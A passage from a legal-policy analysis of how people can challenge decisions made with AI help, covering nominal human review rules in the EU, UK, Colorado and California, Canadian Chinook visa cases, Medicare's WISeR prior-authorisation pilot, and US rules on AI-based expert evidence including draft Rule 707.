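The order covers violations that occur before the cut-off. Even if xAI later lost, Weiser's office could not pursue a company for a nominal review in January 2027 unless the court had ruled and the 14 days had run out by then. The office could act on violations that happened or continued after the cut-off. The Act still applies to companies in the meantime, but they will have little to fear from breaking it.

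Even without the stay, enforcement would be fairly light. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, companies have 60 days to cure a violation, and rejected applicants get no new right to sue. Crenshaw also quotes the department's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wanted this policy written into the rules, because a statement of intent does not bind anyone later.

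### California: two laws with different reach

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan describes a three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must weigh it together with whatever else bears on the case, and must have the power to decide differently as a result.

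The recruiter who signs the list unread fails this test. If she studies the applications but has no idea what a score of 87 means, she fails it too. Colorado asks for expertise in the subject of the decision, so a good judge of accountants may qualify there without understanding the tool. California requires some understanding of the tool, which the Detroit detective lacked. (Neither law would have covered his arrest warrant.)

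California's law does not presume that the output mattered, and its test does not mention time. It applies only to businesses above thresholds such as annual revenue of about $28 million or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, whereas Colorado's law applies to organisations of every size, including nonprofits. Even if the applicant in 140th place could show that no human considered him, a California business may not have to offer him an opt-out or a human appeal if it breaks no discrimination law, used the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose.

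California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, a year after he vetoed a similar bill, SB 7. As introduced, SB 947 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, and would have required a person to investigate independently. That approach fits what the Amsterdam appeal judges found missing at Uber. An investigator has to look beyond the information the system has already gathered, which a reviewer could comply without doing. The requirement would not help applicants who were never hired.

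### Which test is hardest to pass with a nominal review

The next table assumes that a large company rejects the applicant in 140th place and that everyone knows what the recruiter did:

| Law | She approved the list unread | She read only the top ten | She studied every application and saw the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Applies | Applies | Probably does not apply, unless the ranking in practice settles the outcome |
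| UK, 2025 Act | Applies | Very probably applies | Probably does not apply |
| Colorado, adopted rules | Applies | Applies | Presumed to apply, but the company can probably rebut this |
| California, privacy regulations | Applies | Applies | Does not apply, if she understood the score and could depart from it |

When the facts are known, the laws mostly agree, and none of them treats a person as the decision-maker just because they signed. The laws differ in how they handle disputed facts. The facts are usually in dispute because the company's file shows only that a recruiter approved the list.

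Colorado's test is the hardest to pass in that situation. A company there has to produce evidence of what the recruiter read and of the time, authority and expertise she had, and a signature proves none of these. The British test is the least definite, so much will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful". California's test is clearer than Britain's but easier to satisfy on paper than Colorado's, because a company can train recruiters to interpret the scores and give them authority to depart from those scores, but still allow only 20 seconds per file.

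The European test in SCHUFA may cover a case that a procedural checklist can miss. A recruiter may have ten hours, full authority and long experience, read every application, and still simply follow the ranking. Colorado's adopted rules would probably let her company rebut the presumption. The SCHUFA test could still apply to her decisions, at least in principle, because it depends on how strongly she draws on the ranking. In practice, a court would struggle to measure this from her decisions alone because, as the Chamber noted, people also agree with a ranking when it is right.

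A company could measure how much the tool's ranking influences its recruiter by hiding the ranking from her for a random half of its vacancies and comparing her choices. If she invites five of the tool's top ten on average when she can't see the ranking and nine when she can, the ranking is changing about four invitations per vacancy. This would be far better evidence of whether the ranking influences her than a log of opened files. Few companies will volunteer for such a test while no law requires it and a bad result would bring legal duties.

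### What a burden of proof changes

Suppose the applicant in 140th place suspects that nobody read his application. The company says its recruiter considered everyone, but it kept no record. If he has to prove that the decision was automated, he will probably lose because the company held all the evidence, whereas the missing record counts against the company if it has to prove that the recruiter formed her own view. The burden of proof largely explains why the Uber drivers lost in 2021 and won in 2023. EU law has no presumption like Colorado's, but it requires organisations to show that they comply with its basic principles, which gives a court some reason to ask them for proof.

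The burden also makes records worth the effort of keeping. The law firm Seyfarth noted that under either of Colorado's August drafts, companies might have to preserve evidence of independent human judgement. The benefits officer's itemised statement would be good evidence, much stronger than a form on which every recruiter ticks "I conducted an independent review".

Less welcome responses are also possible. A company might replace scores with summaries to take advantage of the exclusion, or hire somebody to produce plausible notes. It can also accept that the law applies and send the disclosures. For an employer with a tool that works well, that may be the honest choice, because it can then say that it sorted applicants mostly by the tool's ranking. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*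 includes an example notice telling an applicant that an automated score counted equally with the scores from the employees who interviewed him.

But a company that accepts the law's duties must know something about its tool. Under the same draft, a company that could not explain how the tool materially influenced a decision would breach its duty to disclose. An employer with an unexplained score would therefore need either an explanation from the vendor or good evidence that the score did not matter, and companies have often had neither.

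The presumption is limited in practice because the company first decides for itself whether it could rebut it. If it concludes that it could, it need not send the applicant the disclosure that Colorado requires after a rejection, and the applicant may never learn what part the ranking played. The applicant can't sue under the Act to challenge that conclusion. The attorney general can, but may not even open an investigation while the stay lasts.

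## Challenging a decision by an official or a company

Once a person has taken a real part in a decision, most of the special rules on automated decisions stop applying, and anyone challenging the decision has to rely on older law. Challenging an official's decision usually means asking a court to review it, while a challenge to a company's decision depends on what the contract, discrimination law or the rules of the industry allow. The challenger has to find out that AI played a part, obtain its output, show that a mistake affected the outcome, and find someone with the power to correct it.

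### Getting hold of the finding

People who don't know that AI was used can't ask about it. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also warns, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that gaps in regulation will leave some of those affected without redress.

Claimants also have little time. In judicial review, a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. In England, a claimant must apply for it promptly, and at most three months after the decision. A public body has a month to answer a request for someone's personal data and can take two more if the request is complex. If a woman gets a refusal letter that doesn't mention AI and asks for her data the next day, the answer could arrive just as the deadline passes. Once a case is under way, the public body must be candid with the court about how it decided, but she needs an arguable ground to get that far.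 She will do better if she asks specifically for the AI's output, the documents it received and the log of what the official opened, because a request for "my file" may bring her little more than copies of her own letters.

Companies often refuse such requests by claiming trade secrecy. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the 2025 case about the customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract. She had already won a ruling in Austria that the credit agency owed her more information, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had done enough.

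The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The Court found the rule incompatible with EU law because it fixed the result in advance.

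Having a judge read the formula in private is a sensible compromise, but the judge won't know, for example, that the customer moved house last year, and the customer may never see the formula. Telling the customer which data would have changed the result avoids most of this problem, because she learns what to check and competitors learn little about the method.

The right also applies only to automated decisions, so a lender whose staff genuinely decide may not owe her this explanation. The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation of the AI's role, which covers decisions people make based on its output, but only for listed high-risk uses.

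### Finding a mistake that matters

An explanation is useful if it gives the challenger something to investigate. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An employer that tells an applicant it considered "employment information" has told him almost nothing. If the employer says that the record shows four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, he can check the record and ask how the employer applied the requirement.

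The mistake also has to affect the result. If the system overlooked a job that brings the applicant's experience to only eight months, the error is real but he still has too little experience to qualify. His challenge should succeed if it overlooked six years. Thornhill separates correcting a wrong fact from disputing the use of a score, which matters because a score can be worthless even when the person's data is accurate.

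### The escalator business

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian aged 33, wanted to open a business in Canada that would install and service lifts and escalators. In March 2022 a visa officer in Ankara refused him a work permit. The letter said only that the officer was not satisfied Haghshenas would leave Canada at the end of his stay, given the purpose of his visit. In notes that did not come with the letter, the officer criticised his business plan. The plan projected a first-year profit of more than $540,000 without evidence of any potential clients, and it budgeted for an office but not a warehouse.

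Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook, which presents information from its main case system in a more convenient form. Haghshenas argued that the department's decision in his case rested on AI. He said no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input and how that affected applicants.

The Federal Court (2023) dismissed his case. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but the evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision. Under *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court's leading judgment on judicial review, the judge had to examine the record and the decision and ask whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He wrote that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

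Other rules worked against Haghshenas. Visa applicants are entitled to only a low level of procedural fairness, and courts presume that an officer has considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. As for the missing notes, an applicant who wants to see the working file has to ask for it.

Brown's approach can catch some AI errors. Suppose Haghshenas had included a signed contract with a client and a summary had left it out. The officer's remark that there was no evidence of clients would have been false. A judge could have seen this by comparing the notes with the application, without knowing anything about Chinook. Haghshenas pointed to no such document. The approach is much weaker where software affects a decision without leaving a visible mistake, for instance by putting the least favourable facts at the top of the screen.

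Proving that kind of influence requires records, and the department had not kept them all. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence*, the department told the court in the 2022 case *Ocran* that it did not keep the spreadsheets Chinook generated. The judge decided the case on other grounds and left open whether the missing spreadsheets made the official record deficient.

*Haghshenas* is also a weak precedent for AI that recommends a decision. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* notes that, according to the department, Chinook does not use AI for decision-making or recommend outcomes. The court therefore did not have to decide what happens when a system recommends refusal and the officer agrees. *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions*, by the Canadian law firm Torkin Manes, lists largely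 unresolved questions that include how far a tribunal may delegate to AI and whether courts will scrutinise bias in the system.

Later applicants fared no better. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes a woman who complained that the decisions on her and her family were largely the same. The court said that the decisions rested on the same documents and that different reasons would have been more worrying. It dismissed her claims about Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence", citing *Haghshenas* and three other 2023 cases. In *Mehrara* (2024), applicants again challenged refusals made with Chinook. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that judgment entitles an applicant to know "not much at all" about the technology.

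The judges are right that using a tool is not in itself a flaw. But they ask applicants for evidence that only the department could have, and in *Ocran* the department had not kept it. Colorado puts the burden on the organisation for this reason.

The department does use AI elsewhere. It says in a government answer published on openparliament.ca that analytic tools identify routine applications, such as some visitor visas, and can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically. Everything else goes to an officer, and only an officer can refuse. An officer who knows how the sorting works can tell when the system did not clear a file. A challenge to that arrangement would raise the question that *Haghshenas* left open.

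### What the official knew about the system

English law offers a ground for challenge that Haghshenas did not have in this form. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that officials who rely on AI must inquire into the AI itself. Huq builds this argument on a 1970s dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester.

The local council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left it little time to select pupils for the autumn. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary had power to intervene only if the council was acting unreasonably, and he ordered it to return to the original plan to replace them.

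Lord Diplock, a judge in the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not informed himself adequately, because he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

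A benefits officer who is given a fraud score of 87 for a claimant is in a similar position if she doesn't know whether the system has ever been right about people who have recently separated. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry covers the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The amount of inquiry required should depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relied on the system. The score's error rate matters a great deal if the score was her main reason for stopping the payments, but hardly at all if she read the bank statements and would have stopped them anyway.

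Challenges are difficult because courts leave public bodies wide latitude over what to look into. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that a judge should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. An agency with a vendor's brochure advertising 99% accuracy might pass that test. But the Court of Appeal said in 2019 that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is for the official to have the relevant information.

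The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the usual standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about the system becomes central to a rational decision once the official relies on it. Huq's approach is less demanding for judges because they would not need a new test. But it depends on judges recognizing that an error rate can be as essential as the teachers' cooperation was, and Craig has some reason to doubt that they will.

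How to challenge a decision that rests on AI analysis is still mostly a matter of debate among lawyers. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) sets out principles that claimants could use against officials who defer to machines, but courts had not yet applied them that way. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave a lecture on how judicial review is and isn't yet suited to scrutinising AI.

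The nearest precedent comes from equality law. In 2020 Ed Bridges won an appeal against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition in public. The force had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, partly because the manufacturer kept its training data confidential. The Court of Appeal found the secrecy understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own legal duty. It also held that having officers review each match before acting was not enough, since people make mistakes in identification too. A claimant who can show that a system may disadvantage a protected group should consider equality law before the duty to inquire, because a court has already applied it to software.

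### Delegation and reasons

Another ground is that the official signed a decision that somebody else made. In 1970 an English court quashed a planning refusal by the housing minister. His policy was to refuse permission to dig up good farmland unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The judge held that the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though the housing minister had signed it.

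An official who always follows a score might lose a challenge on the same reasoning. A single claimant will find it hard to prove that the official always does so, because she sees only one decision, in which the official agreed with the score. She needs figures for the whole office, and even those are weak evidence if the system is usually right. A written policy telling staff not to depart from the score would be much stronger evidence.

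Inadequate reasons are easier to spot. English law has no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes impose one and judges sometimes require reasons out of fairness. Where the duty exists, the reasons must let the reader understand why the official decided the main points in dispute as they did. "The system assessed your claim as high risk" does not do that. But a language model can produce a page of fluent reasons in seconds, so inadequate reasons will probably become a less useful ground of challenge as officials use AI to write their letters. It is then better to ask whether the reasons accurately reflect what is in the file.

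American courts ask something close to that. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court sets aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained in 1983 that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The court reviews the record the agency had and the reasons it gave at the time, so the agency's lawyers can't defend the decision later with new reasons. A court may therefore set aside a refusal that contradicts the file, whether a person or a model wrote it.

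American law is less helpful to someone who suspects that the signatory never thought about the case. In 1936, in a dispute over fees at livestock markets, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though assistants may sift the evidence first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have been allowed to question the agriculture secretary about how he had studied the record. Courts still refuse to examine an official's thinking without strong signs of bad faith. A log showing that an official never opened the file records her actions, not her thoughts, so it ought to be easier to get before a judge, but the challenger first has to find out that it exists.

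### Medicare's WISeR programme

Since January 2026, American patients have faced several of these problems together. The traditional form of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people who are over 65 or have disabilities, rarely required doctors to seek approval before treatment. Under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), doctors in six states need advance approval for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine and kyphoplasty, an operation for spinal fractures. If they go ahead without it, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

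The government hired a technology company for each state. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) explains that doctors upload records to a portal and the AI quickly approves requests that meet the criteria. The head of the Oklahoma vendor says that 88% of requests with supporting clinical data are approved immediately. The rest go to people. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reproduces a statement from the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay.

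The vendors earn a share of what Medicare saves, up to 20% according to Terzo (2026) in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Poor quality scores also reduce their pay, but only by 5–10%, the digital rights group EFF found.

EFF requested the programme's records in January, sued in March, and published roughly the first thousand pages in September with *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Vendors were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request had waited 83 days. According to EFF, two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington state, denied more than it approved. Terzo gives 5,944 denials by two vendors from the same release. Rounding can't explain so large a gap, so anyone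 relying on either number would need to check it against the government's status report.

A second release of more than 800 pages followed in October, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026) report in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. It included letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors. Hanson quotes from them in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and the Arizona vendor had sent no letters. CMS told Virtix that some "denial patterns" raised questions and that providers had complained of blank or incomplete letters. A patient who receives a blank letter has no stated reasons to check for mistakes.

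None of this proves that AI caused a wrong denial. The New Jersey vendor accepted full responsibility for its backlog, and the Arizona vendor said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The most suggestive evidence comes from doctors. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness as the reason to refuse surgery. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a denial about the middle of the back. An AI system or a tired reviewer could have made either mistake. Those doctors have a good case whatever the cause, because both mistakes are easy to prove from the file.

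The government has a reasonable case for checking these services. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13, rose by nearly 700% in two years, and its inspector general warned of fraud. CMS says the coverage rules have not changed, and emergency care is exempt. Abe Sutton, who runs the office responsible, says the aim is to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care", but he concedes that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. Checks do not require paying the checker more for each refusal, since Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews.

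Those contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but the WISeR vendors' determinations bind them, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog that analysed a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The organisation that issues a denial therefore can't disagree with it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. It did not decide whether the programme is lawful in other respects.

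### Getting someone to look again

A doctor whose WISeR request is rejected can resubmit it with more information or ask to speak with another clinician, according to Virtix Health's website. The ordinary Medicare appeals process is available only after Medicare denies a claim for payment, so a provider generally has to give the treatment and risk not being paid before anyone can formally appeal. A patient who can't find a doctor willing to do that can turn only to the vendor.

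Other systems arrange reconsideration differently:

| Form | What it can correct | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data and run the system again | A wrong or missing fact | The fault lies in the system |
| Resubmit to the same vendor | A gap in the paperwork | The same tool reads the file again |
| Conversation with the vendor's clinician | A misreading of the patient's records | The clinician has no time or freedom to disagree |
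| Fresh human review without AI, as in Colorado | Undue reliance on the finding | The reviewer knows the first result and repeats it |
| Appeal to an independent body | Errors of fact or judgement, often with new evidence | It takes months, and few people try |
| Judicial review | An unlawful or irrational decision | The court sends the case back, and the official may lawfully refuse again |

Colorado's human review must be done without AI. The ban stops a company from "reviewing" a score by running a second copy of the same model, but it also denies the reviewer a tool that might find a missing document. A narrower ban that let the reviewer consult AI after recording her own view would probably keep most of the benefit.

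The bar does not address the human's first decision, which can influence the reviewer just as much. A company can reduce this risk by hiding the earlier result from the reviewer. But people ask for reconsideration only when they have lost, so the reviewer could still guess the result unless the company also mixed in some files it had approved, as the benefits office did with cleared claims.

Thornhill also asked Colorado to protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending. For someone who needs a payment to cover rent, this could matter more than who conducts the review, because she may lose her home during a six-month review even if she eventually wins.

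### Why individual appeals are a weak check

People rarely appeal denials by private Medicare Advantage plans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year, or 7.7% of requests. According to a headline linked from Terzo's article, patients never appealed nine in ten of those denials and won four in five of the appeals they brought. On those figures, appeals overturned about 330,000 denials, and about 3.7 million were never appealed.

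Now take a WISeR vendor that earns 20% of the saving on a $1,000 treatment, and suppose that Medicare patients appeal and win at the same rates. On average, the vendor keeps

$200 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = $184

of the $200 for each denial, so appeals cost it 8%. Even if every appeal against a wrong denial succeeded, it would lose only 10%. The true figure may be higher, because the vendor also earns nothing when a doctor resubmits and Medicare ends up paying. But a vendor that cared only about money would have little reason to pay a clinician for another half-hour with each file.

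An institution can also lose appeals without changing anything. In Australia, tribunal members ruled in individual cases from 2017 that Robodebt's method of calculating debts was unlawful. The government kept using the method and didn't appeal, so no court considered the question. It conceded only in 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. A class action then ended in a large settlement.

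People who sue as a group can afford experts and compare cases, which one person usually can't. In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities sued together after the state used a formula to cut their care budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret until the judge ordered the state to disclose it. The lawsuit showed that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its data as unreliable before building the formula from the rest. None of the claimants could have discovered this from their own file. In 2016 the court held that the process violated their constitutional rights. Group claims are slow, though. Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and the trial is due in late 2027.

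Inspectors can act sooner, without waiting for a complaint. CMS wrote to the New Jersey vendor about its backlog within six weeks of the launch. Inspectors can also sample denials that nobody appealed. Jennifer Oliva's proposed state offices would take on some of this work. According to Monahan, Oliva's model law would also let people sue and require vendors to disclose enough to support patients' appeals. It is better to have both inspectors and appeals, because an inspector who tests a sample will still miss most of the wrongly denied patients.

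Inspectors also need to be independent, but CMS both supervises the vendors and wants the savings. Healthcare Dive reports that members of Congress have asked CMS when it will release its audits of WISeR and how many denials the vendors reversed after talking to the patient's doctor.

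## Challenging an expert witness who relied on AI

A litigant facing an expert witness is better placed than a patient or visa applicant, who usually challenges a decision after it has taken effect, with whatever documents they can get. The litigant's lawyer can ask the judge beforehand to keep the expert's opinion from the jury, and can question the expert under oath.

That request is about *admissibility*, or whether a court will hear a piece of evidence. Weight is how much the judge or jury then believes it. A lawyer who loses the argument on admissibility can still attack the weight, but by then the jury has seen the judge accept the witness as an expert.

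### How federal judges screen experts

American federal courts take their approach from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The lower courts had rejected the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the whole test, and that judges had to assess reliability themselves. It suggested asking:

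- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and it has been through publication;
- what its known or potential error rate is;
- what standards control its use;
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it.

A judge need not use every factor. In a 1999 case about a tyre-failure expert's testimony, the Court extended the duty to experts of all kinds.

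Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert must show that the expertise will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that the method is reliable, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of that method to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has stated that the party must show each of these to be more likely than not. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating the requirements as matters of weight. A judge who thought an expert had too little data would let the jury hear the opinion anyway and leave the other side to point out the problem.

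Suppose an accountant has a language model sort 40,000 payments into business and personal spending, then testifies that a company director took $2 million. Her data are insufficient if the model never received half of the accounts. To show that the method is reliable, she needs results from tests on payments whose purpose was already known. To show that she applied it reliably, she needs to have used the tested version on records similar to those in the tests. These last two requirements closely match PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied. Even thirty years in accountancy can't replace the test results, because that experience doesn't show how often the model classifies a family holiday as a business trip.

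Some state courts still use the older test of general acceptance, which can also exclude AI evidence. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington state, the defence had a phone video of the shooting that its expert had sharpened with AI software. The expert did not know what videos the developers had trained the software on. The prosecution's analyst found that the sharpened version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software had supplied most of what the jurors would have seen. The judge excluded the sharpened video because forensic video analysts had not accepted the method.

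Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible information if others in their field would reasonably rely on that kind of information, as a doctor relies on a nurse's notes. It strictly limits what they may tell the jury about that information. The rule suits AI poorly because a whole profession can adopt a tool before anyone has measured how often it makes mistakes. Even if most accountants start using chatbots to sort payments, a judge should ask for the error rate under Rule 702.

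### The analyst who did not come to court

In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment also gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, which normally means cross-examining them. The right covers "testimonial" statements, roughly those made mainly to provide evidence, and courts have often treated laboratory reports prepared for a prosecution as testimonial.

*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) concerned whether prosecutors could have a substitute analyst testify in place of the one who did the tests. Police found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large amount of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state laboratory, tested the material, wrote up notes and signed a report. She had left the laboratory by the time of the trial, and the prosecution called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who had taken no part in the tests. He read her papers, told the jury what she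 had done, and gave his "independent opinion" that the items were methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis. Smith received a four-year sentence.

The Arizona appeal court accepted this because Longoni was available for cross-examination and had mentioned Rast's work only to explain his opinion. The Supreme Court disagreed. Longoni had never tested anything, so his opinion had value only if Rast had run those tests on those items and got those results. The jury had therefore heard her statements as true, however the prosecution described them. If Rast had mixed up two samples, Smith's lawyer could not have found out by questioning Longoni. The Court sent the case back for the Arizona courts to decide whether her notes and report were testimonial.

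Prosecutors could try to comply with *Smith* by having the substitute say less. Suppose Longoni had testified only that in his opinion the material was methamphetamine, without mentioning Rast. The jury would not have heard her words, but his opinion would have depended on them just as much. Courts have split over whether *Smith* also forbids this. According to Furman, a survey of lower-court cases found that most courts seem to think it does, and the committee put off any change to Rule 703 because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question.

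The majority view seems right. If a substitute may rely on the report but not mention it, the defence is worse off than Smith was, because the jury doesn't learn that somebody else did the work. But a strict rule can be hard to follow, because a dozen people may handle one DNA sample, and analysts die or move away before old cases come to trial. A laboratory can sometimes test the material again, or the new expert can work from the raw data. If neither is possible, the prosecution may lose good evidence.

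### When the missing analyst is a machine

If Arizona's laboratory had installed software that reads the chemical trace and prints "methamphetamine", Rast might still have had to testify that she loaded the right sample and followed the procedure. But the defendant would have had no absent analyst to confront about what the substance was.

Courts usually reason that only people make statements. The federal rules limit hearsay, the out-of-court statements that courts generally exclude, to what a *person* asserted. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court heard the case of a driver whose blood had tested positive for alcohol and the drug PCP. The laboratory's director interpreted the printouts in court, but the technicians who had run the machines did not testify. The court held that the raw data came from the machines, not the technicians, so the driver had no right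 to confront the technicians about it. A dissenting judge thought the technicians should have testified because the results depended on their work.

This is tolerable for a machine that measures alcohol, because the reading is narrow, the chemistry is well established, and the defence can ask for the calibration records. It works less well for software that takes over the analyst's judgement. As a laboratory automates more of the interpretation, it has to bring fewer people to court, even though the conclusion is no more certain and may be harder to question.

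A decent reply is that somebody can test software on 300 samples with known contents, which a defendant can't do with Rast. The result would be more informative than an hour of cross-examination. This reply works only if the defence can get the software or someone independent has tested it.

### Rule 707, the rule that stalled

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is unclear whether it applies when a party offers AI output without an expert. Furman gives the example of face recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The party still has to authenticate the output, for instance by showing under Rule 901(b)(9) that the system produces an accurate result. But the standard is low. The party needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that the item is what the party says it is.

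In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* recommended publishing a draft Rule 707 on "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Such evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702 if it would have been expert testimony coming from a human. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee voted eight to one, and Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* identifies the Justice Department as the lone dissenter. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that members did not necessarily support the version they had sent out.

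The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The most common complaint was about the word "machine". WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free enterprise, pointed out that a dictionary definition would cover any computer printout. *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), from the American Association for Justice, whose members represent injured people, raised a similar concern, warning that courts would apply the rule inconsistently. Written testimony to the Committee in January objected to making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for use on algorithms.

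The criminal defence lawyers' association, NACDL (2026), welcomed the effort but asked for a pause because the technology was changing so fast. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

Some critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to do without one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered in a comment quoted by Law360 that "the status quo already allows this." She is right, and the objection would be stronger if Rule 702 already blocked such evidence. But a party might still read a new rule as guidance on how to avoid paying for an expert.

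The committee tried to meet that concern in May 2026. Its revised draft, which Furman sets out in full, covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines. A party would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, and could use other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. A draft note tells judges what to look at:

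- whether the inputs were good enough, including whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it;
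- whether the opponent has learned as much about how it works as a human expert would have had to disclose.

Under the note, a judge should usually reject a system whose results nobody can explain. The party offering it could overcome this with an expert who describes the system's training and with validation studies that show a low error rate. This is a sensible compromise. Nobody can fully explain how a fingerprint examiner reaches a conclusion either, but black-box studies have measured how often examiners are wrong.

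The new definition may not be much narrower than the old one. It covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which arguably includes a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's sales.

The committee decided in May not to publish the revised draft and to have technology experts examine it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the October session is meant to decide whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes are necessary at all.

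The session took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, recounts that it opened with a panel on deepfakes, where a lawyer from OpenAI doubted that science would ever offer a way to detect AI images. Forged evidence is a different problem from unreliable analysis, and the session gave courts no rule for judging analysis. Rule 707 is still a draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Lawyers can still use the five factors when they argue under Rule 702, but judges don't have to follow them.

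### Treating AI output as hearsay

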